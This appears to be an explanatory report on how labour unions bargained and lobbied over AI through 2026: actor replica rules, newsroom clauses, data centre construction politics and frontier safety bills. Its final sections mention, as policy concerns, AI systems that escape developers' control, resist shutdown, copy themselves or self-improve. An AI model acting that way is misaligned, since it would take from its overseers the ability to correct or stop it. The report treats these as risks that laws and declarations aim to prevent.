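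Stunt performers and actors who play non-human characters are more exposed to synthetics than other performers, because those are the jobs for which a studio could most easily claim additional value. Passoja, a union member, told LAist in 2023 that he was most worried about these two groups. Crabtree-Ireland says producers usually justify synthetics with scenes too dangerous or physically impossible for a human, or with characters who are themselves artificial. The union plans to answer that a replica of a real performer, who must consent and be paid, could do the same dangerous scene.

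### What a scanned actor can refuse

Suppose a studio hires an actor to play a detective in a film that starts shooting in August 2027, and scans her on set. The table combines the 2023 rules with the 2026 changes.

| What the studio does | Her consent | Her pay |
|---|---|---|
| Scans her | Needed at least 48 hours ahead, or on hiring if that is later | Scanning counts as work time |
| Alters a shot within the script she received | Not needed | Nothing extra |
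| Creates a new scene for the same film | Needed, with a reasonably specific description | Daily rate for the days it would have taken, plus residuals |
| Dubs her into Spanish with a replica | Needed | No rate in the new rule, but she can refuse without a fee |
| Puts the replica in a sequel | Needed again | Further payment in most cases |
| Licenses the film for AI training | Not needed | Nothing guaranteed |

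If the new scene would have taken three days and she works for the union minimum, which will be about $1,320 a day by then, she should receive just under $4,000. But the producer makes the estimate and has an obvious interest in deciding that two days would have been enough.

The exception in the second row lets producers alter a performance without new consent if they stay within what the script called for. Under the 2023 wording, a studio might have rewritten the script after filming and argued that the altered scene matched it. The 2026 contract counts only a script that the actor had received by the last day she performed the scene. It also applies the same protections to replicas built from ordinary footage, so a studio can't avoid them by not scanning the actor.

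In 2024, SAG-AFTRA told members that a producer could keep using an actor's digital replica during a strike if the actor had already agreed to that specific use. The new contract improves the actor's position by barring any use during a strike that requires consent if the actor could have refused to work. If a studio sells the replica, the studio stays responsible for these obligations unless the buyer accepts them in writing and the union approves the buyer's finances.

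An actor may also create and own a replica of herself and license it to studios. Until 2026 she had to negotiate the whole fee. Producers now owe her at least the minimum daily rate, plus residuals where a live performance would have earned them. She has the least control in the case in the table's last row, where a model trained on her film might help to generate a different detective. She would be owed nothing because the detective doesn't look or sound like her.

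### Digital replica laws in California and New York

Union contracts don't protect a student filmmaker's cast or an influencer hired for one advertisement. SAG-AFTRA therefore campaigned for two California laws, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed at the union's Los Angeles headquarters in September 2024.

AB 2602 restricts contracts that let a company use a person's digital replica in place of work they would have done in person. SAG-AFTRA describes the law as requiring both a reasonably specific description of the use and representation by a lawyer or union, but the statute voids a clause only when both are missing. An actor whose lawyer let her sign a broadly worded clause could therefore still be bound by it. The law does protect people with no adviser from such clauses, and they are the most likely to sign away their voice for a day's pay.

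California's AB 1836 requires the estate's consent before a producer uses a replica of a dead performer, and it ended earlier exemptions for film and television. SAG-AFTRA also backed a December 2025 New York law that makes advertisers disclose synthetic performers. It has supported the NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress that would give everyone a federal right over replicas of their voice and likeness. On frontier safety, it supported California's SB 1047 and the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

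### The British vote to refuse scanning

Equity, the British performers' union, had no collective AI terms in film and television when it asked members in December 2025 whether they would refuse to be scanned on set. The TUC reports that 99.6% said they would. According to IBC, turnout was 75.1% of the 7,732 eligible members, or roughly 5,800 people. The ballot is a much better measure of opinion than the American ratification vote.

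The ballot was indicative, so it tested support but had no legal force. Members could not lawfully refuse scans as industrial action without a separate statutory ballot. Pact, the producers' trade body, replied that most productions don't scan performers and that those that do usually need the scans for editing or special effects. It said it had offered terms in line with those in other countries and that Equity wanted broader protection against future uses, iAfrica reported.

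Pact improved its offer in January 2026, on the day of a deadline set by Equity. Paul Fleming, Equity's general secretary, said that the vote by Equity's members had "focused the minds of producers", according to BroadwayWorld's *Performers Offered Better AI Protections After Ballot* (2026). Fleming has an interest in crediting his members, but the timing supports his claim. Equity kept open the threat of a statutory ballot while talks continued.

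In November the two sides reached a three-year deal with what Equity called the first collective AI protections for performers in British film and television (C21Media, *Union Equity secures UK-first AI protections for performers*, 2026). *Equity secures AI protections for performers* (Creamer, 2026) reports that the deal covers digital likenesses and raises minimum pay by 24% for the biggest films and 9% for television. Equity recommended that members accept it in a ballot that closed on November 30. A contract will probably protect members better than refusing to be scanned, since a producer can now build a replica from ordinary footage.

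### AI clauses in newsrooms

Journalists' unions have mostly bargained over who checks AI text, whether AI can lead to job losses and who gets the money from licensing articles. A 2024 contract at Ziff Davis, the American publisher of Mashable and PCMag, bars layoffs and cuts to base pay that result from generative AI.

Politico provided the clearest test of such a clause. Its 2024 contract with the PEN Guild, which represents its journalists, requires 60 days' notice before the company introduces AI that would materially affect their duties. The contract also requires that a human oversee any AI used to gather news and that the result meet the newsroom's ethical standards. Politico then published AI-written live summaries of that year's Democratic convention and vice-presidential debate, and later launched a tool that wrote policy reports for subscribers.

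The union took both products to arbitration and won in November 2025. The arbitrator found that Politico had failed to give the required notice, bargain or ensure human oversight. Politico could not avoid its obligations under the contract by treating the reports as separate from its journalism. This matters to other newsrooms because publishers often develop AI products outside the editorial department. But the ruling came more than a year after the convention, long after readers had seen the summaries.

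The French newspaper Le Monde agreed with its unions to give journalists 25% of certain licensing income, including money from its deal with OpenAI. French copyright law helped by entitling journalists to a fair share of what publishers earn from some online uses of their articles. American publishers have no such duty, so unions in the United States have to win a share in their contracts.

### Developers that never signed a contract

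The most serious criticism of these agreements is that the companies building the models are usually not party to them. A developer that copies films or articles from the internet has no employer's duty to notify SAG-AFTRA, and no arbitrator can order it to pay. The 2026 notice rule applies when a studio sells a licence, so it doesn't cover a developer that takes the material without one.

The unions want to use copyright to make developers buy licences, and then to bargain for a share of the money. Studios usually hold the copyright in screenwriters' work, so the WGA has had to lobby its members' employers to sue. In late 2024, after *The Atlantic* reported that AI developers had trained models on dialogue from tens of thousands of films and television episodes, the guild told studios to "come off the sidelines", a demand that Henerson (2026) revisits in the guild's magazine. Disney and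 Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed that September. Those cases could establish that developers must pay studios, but they wouldn't oblige the studios to pay writers.

This strategy has had mixed results for book authors, who generally keep their copyright. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to settle a class action over pirated copies. But the judge had ruled three months earlier that training on lawfully bought books was fair use and so needed no permission. If higher courts adopt that view, a developer could buy one copy of a film or book and train on it without owing its creators anything more.

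Voices and faces are protected differently, because copyright covers a recording but not the sound of someone's voice. Performers rely on replica laws and on agreements with developers willing to negotiate. SAG-AFTRA signed one with the voice company Replica Studios in January 2024. It included rules for storing replicas securely, which the Hollywood contract lacked until 2026. A company that sells voices to studios has good reason to sign, because its customers need performers' consent anyway. A developer of a general-purpose model has much less reason unless a court or legislature requires it.

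## Building trades unions and the data centre boom

Data centres are buildings full of computers that need extensive wiring, cooling and power, so AI companies urgently need the electricians and other skilled tradespeople whom construction unions represent. OpenAI estimates that its plans to 2030 would take about 20% more skilled tradespeople than now exist, according to GBCA, a contractors' association. Most construction unions want AI companies to build more data centres, but several other unions want construction to stop until Congress regulates AI.

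### The case for building

Construction workers move from project to project, so a union electrician's income depends on whether there is a next job. Data centres account for only 2.3% of American construction spending, but they provide much of the work in some places. In the Associated Press's *In the PR battle for AI data centers* (2026), a union official in Columbus, Ohio, estimates that data centres account for at least 40% of the hours that building trades members work in the area. The share is at least half for Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) in Washington.

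Electricians gain the most from the data centre boom. IBEW's *‘Essential to the Future of AI’* (2026) reports that electrical subcontractors receive 45% to 70% of the construction cost of a typical data centre. Other trades benefit from the power plants that supply the sites. A boilermakers' local in southwestern Pennsylvania recruited no apprentices for four years while the region's power plants shut down, and now has a class of more than 200.

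A contractors' survey cited in Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) estimates that about a third of data centre construction is union work, three times the rate for construction overall. In March 2026 OpenAI signed a partnership with North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), a federation of 14 construction unions, and put $1.5 million into training and recruitment, a very small sum for a company whose sites cost billions. The labour agreements for individual sites are worth more to the unions because they normally set pay and working rules for every contractor. The first site under the partnership is in Michigan, and NABTU expects it to employ more than 2,500 tradespeople and apprentices.

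Critics often dismiss these jobs as temporary. Jason Shedlock, who leads Maine's building trades council, replied in Plautz (2026), *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*, that construction "is about a string of temporary jobs". Don Slaiman of Local 26 adds that if unions refuse the work, it will go to states where unions are weaker. This is a good argument against a ban in one state but not against a national ban, which would leave no other state for the work to go to.

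Some members are less enthusiastic than their leaders. Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026) draws on interviews with members of nine union locals. A steward at an Amazon site in California described 58-hour weeks in crowded conditions, and an Ohio apprentice complained that there were "almost no journeymen" to train her. Both used pseudonyms because union officers don't want members to criticise the projects publicly. A few interviews can't show how common these problems are. But if many sites have hardly any qualified electricians to teach apprentices, the growth in apprentice numbers overstates how many people are learning the trade well.

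### The campaign against moratoriums

In its May 2026 campaign, the IBEW gave members a toolkit for lobbying Congress against moratoriums, or temporary legal bans, on building data centres. The union also asked for strong labour standards on the projects and for data centre owners to pay their fair share of electricity costs, so that households don't pay for the extra demand.

Unions have had more visible effects in the states. In Maine, they supported a bill to study possible restrictions, then withdrew their support when lawmakers added a temporary ban. The governor vetoed the bill. In Colorado, Senator Cathy Kipp proposed clean energy requirements and other rules, and added tax incentives to win over the unions. A labour coalition that includes the AFL-CIO still opposed the bill, arguing that it could push construction into Wyoming. Kipp withdrew it in May. "We worked our butts off to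 give them what they said they wanted," she told Plautz. The unions have thus opposed some of the regulation that they present as the alternative to bans, as well as bans themselves.

Building trades unions accept rules that guarantee union work or good wages. A carpenters' union lobbied for a New Jersey bill requiring data centres to meet wage or labour standards to get tax breaks. In an August statement released by the state of Pennsylvania, the president of North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU) endorsed the state's stricter standards, which also cover electricity costs and the environment.

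Voters, by contrast, have turned against data centres. New York imposed the first statewide moratorium in July 2026, and by December five states had suspended approvals, according to Labor Notes. About 700 cities and counties had bans or pauses. In the November elections, voters passed 45 of 46 ballot measures to restrict data centres.

### The American Infrastructure Alliance

The American Infrastructure Alliance, which went public on September 28, 2026, is a lobbying group of unions and AI companies. Its business backers include OpenAI, the investment firm Blackstone, Blackstone's data centre operator QTS, and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Five national unions have joined: the IBEW, the plumbers and pipefitters, the iron workers, the sheet metal workers and the insulators. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) describes the coalition as "multimillion-dollar"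 but gives no exact budget.

The alliance wants state and local officials to adopt data centre standards in 2027 instead of moratoriums. Under these standards, large users would pay their own electricity costs, and developers would make enforceable commitments on water use and community benefits. The alliance has started in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana and South Carolina. The unions' task is to mobilise members who can persuade officials that companies will build responsibly.

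A survey the alliance funded in Indiana shows why it needs the proposed standards. Only 19% of residents supported new data centres, but support rose to 44% when the question included the standards, according to Indiana Public Media's *Coalition of AI giants, labor unions proposes uniform guardrails* (2026). That is still short of a majority, and people's answers might change if they doubted that companies would keep their promises.

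Kokomo, Indiana, is one example of a city offering terms that construction unions like. Digital Realty, a member of the alliance, has proposed a 476-acre campus there. Mayor Tyler Moore promised that data centres in the city would get no tax abatements and would use local union labour, and the head of the local IBEW branch called his approach "spot on". Moore published his rules in August, before the alliance launched, so the alliance probably deserves little credit for them.

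### What the moratorium bill would stop

On March 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. The House version would ban building new data centres and expanding existing ones (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The bill would also ban exports of AI computing infrastructure to countries without comparable safeguards.

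The ban has no fixed length. It would end once national safeguards ensured the following, as Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) sets out:

- AI products are safe and effective, and don't threaten health, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers benefit from the economic gains of AI and robotics, not just the owners of technology companies.
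- AI doesn't raise utility prices, harm communities or destroy the environment.

These conditions would be hard to meet. Even if Congress passed a strict safety law and a law on electricity prices, construction would still be illegal until Congress also agreed on how to share AI's profits. The sponsors want to slow AI by limiting the hardware it runs on, whereas calls for a pause, including a 2023 open letter the sponsors cite, concern the development of AI models.

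The bill had nine Democratic co-sponsors in the House in June and was unlikely to pass, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

### The unions that want construction to stop

National Nurses United and the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) have formally endorsed the bill. The Association of Flight Attendants' position is less clear. Its president, Sara Nelson, wants a slowdown, but *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reported in June that the union had not formally endorsed the bill. In August, *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) listed the union among the bill's supporters.

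These unions object mainly to what employers do with AI. National Nurses United has fought staffing and clinical software in hospitals, though its co-president, Jamie Brown, also called the growth of data centres a public health and environmental crisis. The AAUP complains that universities sign multimillion-dollar contracts with AI firms whose executives admit they have no defined educational uses. Nelson wants rules against displacement and intrusive monitoring in place before AI spreads further.

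A moratorium would give AI companies a strong reason to accept such rules, because they couldn't expand until Congress passed them. But it would do little about the systems that already worry nurses and professors. Existing data centres would stay open, and a hospital could keep using its staffing software.

The American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees (AFSCME) took a more cautious position. At its August convention, delegates passed *Data Centers* (2026), a resolution opposing public subsidies and asking the union's branches to consider supporting state and local moratoriums, which would give governments time to assess the effects. AFSCME has its own interest in opposing subsidies, since tax breaks reduce the budgets that pay its members.

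### What the AFL-CIO convention decided

The AFL-CIO includes both electricians and flight attendants, so its June 2026 convention in Minneapolis had to find a position that both could accept. Delegates adopted AFL-CIO's *Resolution 7* (2026), a long statement on jobs with a section headed "Good Union Jobs and Responsible Data Center Growth". It makes these demands:

- Union workers in the United States should build, operate and maintain data centres, and make the equipment for them.
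- Data centres should conserve energy and water and pay their fair share of the cost of both.
- Owners should pay their fair share of taxes, which each state would define. Any subsidy should come with labour standards, transparency and "claw-back provisions" that let governments recover the money if a company breaks the conditions.
- Operators should disclose as much as the law permits and engage with unions, communities and local decision makers.

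The section on data centres doesn't mention a moratorium. Liz Shuler, the federation's president, was clearer in an interview with Mueller of the news site Semafor. She said delegates had debated the issue on the convention floor and come out with "a unified approach". When Mueller suggested this meant she wouldn't support a moratorium, Shuler answered, "No."

That unity was limited. A nurse and an electrician can both vote for union labour and lower household bills but disagree about whether the data centre should be built at all. Nelson said the resolution fell short, and AFSCME, an AFL-CIO member, passed its more sceptical resolution two months later. The American Federation of Teachers did follow the AFL-CIO. Its president, Randi Weingarten, had stood beside Sanders when he called for the moratorium, but she said the union was "deferring to the AFL-CIO", even though the AAUP is an affiliate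 of the teachers' union.

The resolution's section on AI says that workers should decide "how and whether" companies develop and deploy the technology, but its section on data centres covers only how to build them. AFSCME's version, by contrast, calls for local people to have a say in whether to allow a data centre.

### Jobs and tax breaks in Saline Township

Saline Township, a farming community of about 2,300 people near Ann Arbor, Michigan, had little choice about accepting a data centre that Oracle will run for OpenAI. Its board refused to rezone farmland for the project. The developer, Related Digital, sued, and the two sides settled. The township had to approve the project and a tax break, and Related Digital promised $10 million in local investment, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center* (2026).

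The job forecasts in the table are Oracle's own, published in *Saline Township, Michigan Data Center*. Cars 108, a local radio station, reported the construction schedule, and Bridge Michigan reported the value of the tax break.

| | Saline Township | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Construction jobs | 2,500–3,000, all union | Oracle |
| Union workers on site by summer 2026 | About 700 | Jacobin |
| Planned construction period | Early 2026 to 2027 | Cars 108 |
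| Permanent jobs on site | 450 | Oracle |
| Support jobs elsewhere in the county | 1,500 | Oracle |
| Local property tax break | 50% for 12 years, worth under $20 million a year | Bridge Michigan |
| State tax break | Exemption from sales and use taxes | Bridge Michigan |

The claim holds up well for construction workers. Even the 700 already on site are a lot of union jobs for one project. But the jobs don't last long. Employing 2,500 people for two full years would provide 5,000 years of work, and the real total will be lower because the workforce builds up gradually. An electrician who wants ten years of steady work needs several more sites like it, which explains why the IBEW treats a moratorium as a serious threat.

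The case is weaker for the community. A project now valued at $43 billion will provide 450 permanent jobs, or about one for every $96 million. The local tax break could cost up to $240 million over 12 years, or roughly $530,000 per permanent job, before counting the state exemption. Including the county's 1,500 forecast support jobs would improve this ratio considerably, but such forecasts are hard to check.

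The subsidy could have been much larger. Oracle asked for a tax break worth about $147 million a year, based on the $43 billion valuation. The township instead based the tax break on the $4.8 billion figure from the time of the settlement and added a claw-back clause. Related said it was "evaluating the validity" of that decision. Related estimated that the township's annual property tax income would still rise from about $754,000 to nearly $3 million by 2028.

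Residents spoke against the tax break for nearly two hours before the vote, although the project has the union labour and claw-back clause the AFL-CIO asks for. Kokomo's promise of union labour without tax abatements suggests that construction unions can get the jobs without defending the subsidies.

The boom also poses longer-term risks to unions. In Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), the veteran organiser Stephen Lerner notes that unions represented 80% of American construction workers at the end of the Second World War and represent 11% now. He argues that very large projects contribute to the decline. When Washington built its Metro in the 1970s and 1980s, union members moved to those well-paid jobs, and non-union firms took over more of the ordinary building. Larger apprentice classes could prevent a repeat by supplying enough workers for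 both, but they would also leave unions with more members to find work for if data centre construction suddenly stopped.

### Whether builders could bargain for other workers

Ginny Hogan's Jacobin article argues that public opposition has put construction unions in a good position to make demands of AI companies on safety, job protection and the distribution of profits. The companies need political help as well as labour. Mike Monroe, NABTU's chief of staff, told Bloomberg Law that "it's helpful to have us in the room" when companies deal with communities. A union could make that help conditional, for example by refusing to speak for a project at a county hearing until the company agreed not to sell software for monitoring union organisers.

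Companies under this kind of pressure make concessions. One developer offered a record $110 million for schools and amenities around a proposed site in Maryland, but local politicians still put the plans on hold. An AI company in that position might well accept limits on its software in exchange for credible local support.

But the unions' power has limits. American law would make it hard for electricians to strike over how a hospital uses AI, so they would have to rely on withholding political support. About two thirds of data centre construction is already non-union, and a company that found the demands too expensive could hire more non-union contractors. The electricians would then lose work for the sake of nurses or call-centre staff, which is a lot for their leaders to ask. NABTU's partnerships have so far concentrated on union hiring and training. The unions are strongest where a project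 needs local approval, and by December 2026 many more places required it than a year earlier.

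## Frontier safety, from state bills to the call for a pause

Several unions have backed rules intended to stop frontier AI systems from killing large numbers of people or escaping their developers' control. Their involvement dates mainly from 2024, when several supported a California bill sponsored by AI safety groups. In December 2026 the president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) went much further and called for a halt to the most dangerous AI development.

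### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, would have applied only to models more powerful than any then in existence. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of a later bill, summarises SB 1047's main requirements. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to adopt a detailed safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to assess the risks and add reasonable safeguards, with an outside auditor checking the work. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and set up a Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers.

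The bill would have made developers civilly liable if they skipped the safeguards and their models caused a disaster, according to The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* (2024). It would also have protected whistleblowers at AI companies, the provision closest to ordinary labour law.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which sponsored SB 1047, named five labour organisations among the bill's supporters in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). These were the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW), the Iron Workers and the California Federation of Labor Unions. Campaigners drew up the list, so it is good evidence that the unions supported the bill but weak evidence of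 how much effort they put into it.

The Iron Workers are the most surprising name, because two years later their national union joined OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, in the American Infrastructure Alliance. But the alliance lobbies for data centres, and a union can consistently want both more data centres and stricter rules for the models that run in them.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill would give the public a false sense of security.

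### Why an actors' union wrote to the governor

SAG-AFTRA took no part in the debate until lawmakers had passed the bill. On September 9, its lobbyist sent Newsom a letter urging him to sign. Variety described this as the union's first intervention on AI risks beyond entertainment. SAG-AFTRA's president and its chief negotiator also signed a letter from more than 125 artists and entertainment figures, which presented the bill as "protecting everyone", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024).

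In its letter, the union noted that SB 1047 would require developers to test for disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the development of biological weapons. As evidence that AI is dangerous, it cited members' experience of people using AI to make fake pornographic images of performers and to steal their likenesses. It called the bill "a measured first step" towards protecting members and the public.

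Members' experiences are a weak argument for SB 1047, because someone can make a fake nude with a cheap image generator, which the bill would not have covered. They do support the more modest point that developers release tools before dealing with abuse they could have foreseen. Jeffrey Bennett, the union's general counsel, gave Variety a better reason. He said the bill covered only very powerful and expensive systems, and asked why developers shouldn't build in "some sensible, basic safety protocols" at that level.

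Supporting the bill probably did the union little harm. Newsom signed its two bills on digital replicas before he vetoed SB 1047. The Verge suggested that groups like SAG-AFTRA saw strategic value in joining the coalition, since they were also campaigning for laws closer to their main concerns. Even so, Hollywood's other unions stayed out, despite having similar concerns about AI.

### The unions on the SB 53 support lists

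Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in 2025 and is much milder. It applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each new frontier model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

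SB 53 doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down, and it sets no standard for what counts as safe enough. A developer can publish a worrying assessment and release the model anyway, as long as its own framework allows this.

Organisations register their positions on a bill with the committees that consider it. The table compares the sponsors' list for SB 1047 with two lists for SB 53 from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The second SB 53 list is in the committee's *SB 53* (2025) analysis for the September 11 hearing.

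| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEIU | Yes | Yes (California branch) | Yes (California branch) |
| Iron Workers | Yes | Yes (California council) | Yes (California council) |
| California Federation of Labor Unions | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| SAG-AFTRA | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| UFCW | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |

SAG-AFTRA's absence doesn't show that it had lost interest. In 2024 it wrote to the governor only after the legislature had finished, so it wouldn't have been on a committee list then either. The California federation's appearance on the second list is more informative, because it registered its support while lawmakers were weakening the bill. By September they had removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

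Labour had a small direct interest in SB 53. The law provides for a 14-member consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, and reserves three of the seats for unions whose members AI affects. The plan must also consider how CalCompute could give priority to existing public employees. These provisions may have made the bill more attractive to SEIU, which represents many of those employees, but they seem too minor to explain why it supported two frontier safety bills in a row.

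Lawmakers also narrowed SB 53's whistleblower protections, which now cover only employees who work on safety risks. An outside tester hired to attack a developer's model is not protected. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 covered contractors as well as employees, and would have fined developers up to $10 million for a first violation.

### How SB 813 lost its seat for workers

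Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote California's law on automated dismissals, also wrote SB 813, on independent assessments of AI. Fathom, a non-profit, sponsored the bill. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), the first version would have given developers immunity from lawsuits over harm caused by AI systems that an approved private body had certified. A worker injured by a certified system could therefore have found it much harder to get compensation from the developer.

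By the summer of 2026, SB 813 no longer included the immunity, and it now offered workers a formal voice in deciding what counts as a safe model. The bill would have created a seven-member state commission to write standards for assessing AI systems, including whether a system goes well beyond the legal minimum on safety. One member would have represented "the legal and economic interests of workers", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

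Amendments on August 24 removed the planned commission, including its seat for workers. They also made clear that no developer has to undergo an assessment. The software industry group BSA welcomed both changes but still had serious concerns about the rest of the bill.

Newsom signed SB 813 in September. The framework it creates is voluntary, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The state's Government Operations Agency must consult working groups of interested parties, which may include unions but are not required to.

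### What the Pro-Human AI Declaration asks for

Unions went further in March 2026, when three labour organisations supported a declaration calling for an outright ban on some kinds of AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, announced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* on March 4. A coalition had drafted the declaration's 33 principles in workshops and ratified them in New Orleans. *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AFT, SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the federation's technology arm, among the supporters. Individual supporters include the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, the former Democratic official Susan Rice and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

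Several clauses of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) deal directly with frontier safety:

- **Superintelligence.** Nobody should develop it until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The term usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost every field.
- **Shutdown.** Human operators must be able to turn off powerful systems promptly.
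- **Self-improvement.** Developers must not design systems that can improve themselves autonomously, copy themselves, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction.
- **Review before development.** Where it isn't obvious that people could control a highly autonomous system, an independent body must review it first and have the power to prohibit it.

The ban on superintelligence goes well beyond SB 1047, which would have let developers build any model they could show to be reasonably safe. But the declaration has no legal force, and it does not specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. Under other clauses, AI's benefits should be "shared broadly" and decisions about transforming work should have democratic support. These clauses are much closer to unions' usual concerns, and a union might sign mainly because of them.

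The clauses on control are also popular. In a poll of 1,004 likely voters published with the declaration, 69% wanted to prohibit superintelligence until it is proven safe. But the question, like those in the AFL-CIO's survey, included no drawbacks.

### What the AFL-CIO Tech Institute signed up to

According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories of the declaration "agree with the spirit" of its principles, so they have not necessarily accepted every clause.

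The AFL-CIO Tech Institute made this explicit in a supplemental statement. It supported the spirit of the principles and affirmed the need for the declaration's five themes, such as "Keeping Humans in Charge". It then listed eight policies of its own. These closely follow the AFL-CIO's October 2025 principles and, like them, don't mention superintelligence, shutdown or self-improvement.

The institute also rejected the idea that AI adoption is inevitable, and wanted workers to help decide "when and how" companies develop and use AI. That position could justify delaying a dangerous model, but in context the institute was mainly concerned with displacement and with the limits of what AI can do in skilled jobs.

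The signature therefore commits the institute to a general outlook but doesn't bind the AFL-CIO or its member unions to any policy on frontier AI. If Congress considered a ban on superintelligence, the federation could stay neutral without breaking a promise. The AFT and SAG-AFTRA signed in their own names, and the declaration's website carries no similar statement from them, so their support for the control clauses is somewhat firmer.

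### What union leaders endorsed beside Bernie Sanders

Six weeks later, on April 16, Senator Bernie Sanders held a press conference on AI with the leaders of six labour organisations. They were Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers (UAW), Randi Weingarten of the AFT, Becky Pringle of the National Education Association (NEA, the country's largest teachers' union), Sara Nelson of the flight attendants' union and Jamie Brown of National Nurses United.

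Reports differ on what they jointly endorsed. Futurism wrote that together they renewed Sanders's call for a pause on AI development until there are safety nets for displaced workers. In the AFT's account, Sanders alone called for a moratorium on data centres. The speakers shared a much less specific view, that AI is too important to leave to billionaires, individual employers or "piecemeal contract fights".

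Later events support the AFT's version. In June Shuler said she would not support a moratorium, and Chrissy Lynch, president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, took the same position in Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). Nelson came closest to Sanders's position in April, saying "we're not going to take one step forward until regulation is in place". Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) described the event as a call for an "equitable rollout" of AI, which is hard to reconcile with stopping its development.

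The event was also mostly about jobs. Shapero's *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers* reports that Sanders asked how the country could put millions of people out of work without a plan. Shuler called the race to advance AI at all costs "reckless and dangerous". Although that sounds like a warning about frontier systems, when she described the threat in a speech 12 days later, she spoke of worker safety, privacy and job security, Broadband Breakfast reported.

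National Nurses United is the clearest exception, because it had formally endorsed Sanders's bill. National Nurses United (2026) told supporters in an April fact sheet that the bill would "enact a pause on A.I. development" by stopping new data centres. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders also presents the bill as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity". So one large union had backed a kind of pause eight months before Weingarten did, though for different reasons. The nurses wanted time to pass laws protecting patients, working people and democracy, and the freedom to decide "how and if" AI would affect their lives.

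### How Weingarten came to catastrophic risk

At the April event, Weingarten spoke about who should run society and asked why unions had to deal with a national problem "contract by contract". By September she was talking about human extinction. On September 15 she appeared at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, a gathering of the movement behind the declaration. Five days later she published a column, AFT's *AI safety must be the priority* (2026), urging officials to give safety as much importance as innovation. She argued that warnings of rogue AI agents that could "dominate and even extinguish humanity" were no longer science fiction, as quoted in VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*.

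Her campaign drew criticism from the far left. The World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) objected that the AFT had agreed its AI safety standard for schools with Microsoft, which funds the union's training academy. It also attacked her for sharing a platform with Bannon. The funding is a fair reason to look closely at the school standard, but it doesn't explain her views on frontier AI, because a union leader trying to please Microsoft would hardly ask the government to halt the industry's most advanced work.

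The school standard also covers a different kind of safety. It requires AI companies to make binding, independently certified commitments on matters such as student data. A chatbot could meet every requirement even if its underlying model helps someone make a biological weapon.

### The pause and the ban on self-improvement

On December 1 Weingarten called for "an immediate pause on the development and deployment" of frontier systems that pose potentially catastrophic or existential risks. The pause would last until "meaningful, enforceable and independently verified safeguards" were in place. She argued that AI is advancing faster than people can understand or govern it, and that commercial competition pushes companies to ignore warnings, including some from their own staff. She also argued that no company should decide by itself how much risk humanity must accept.

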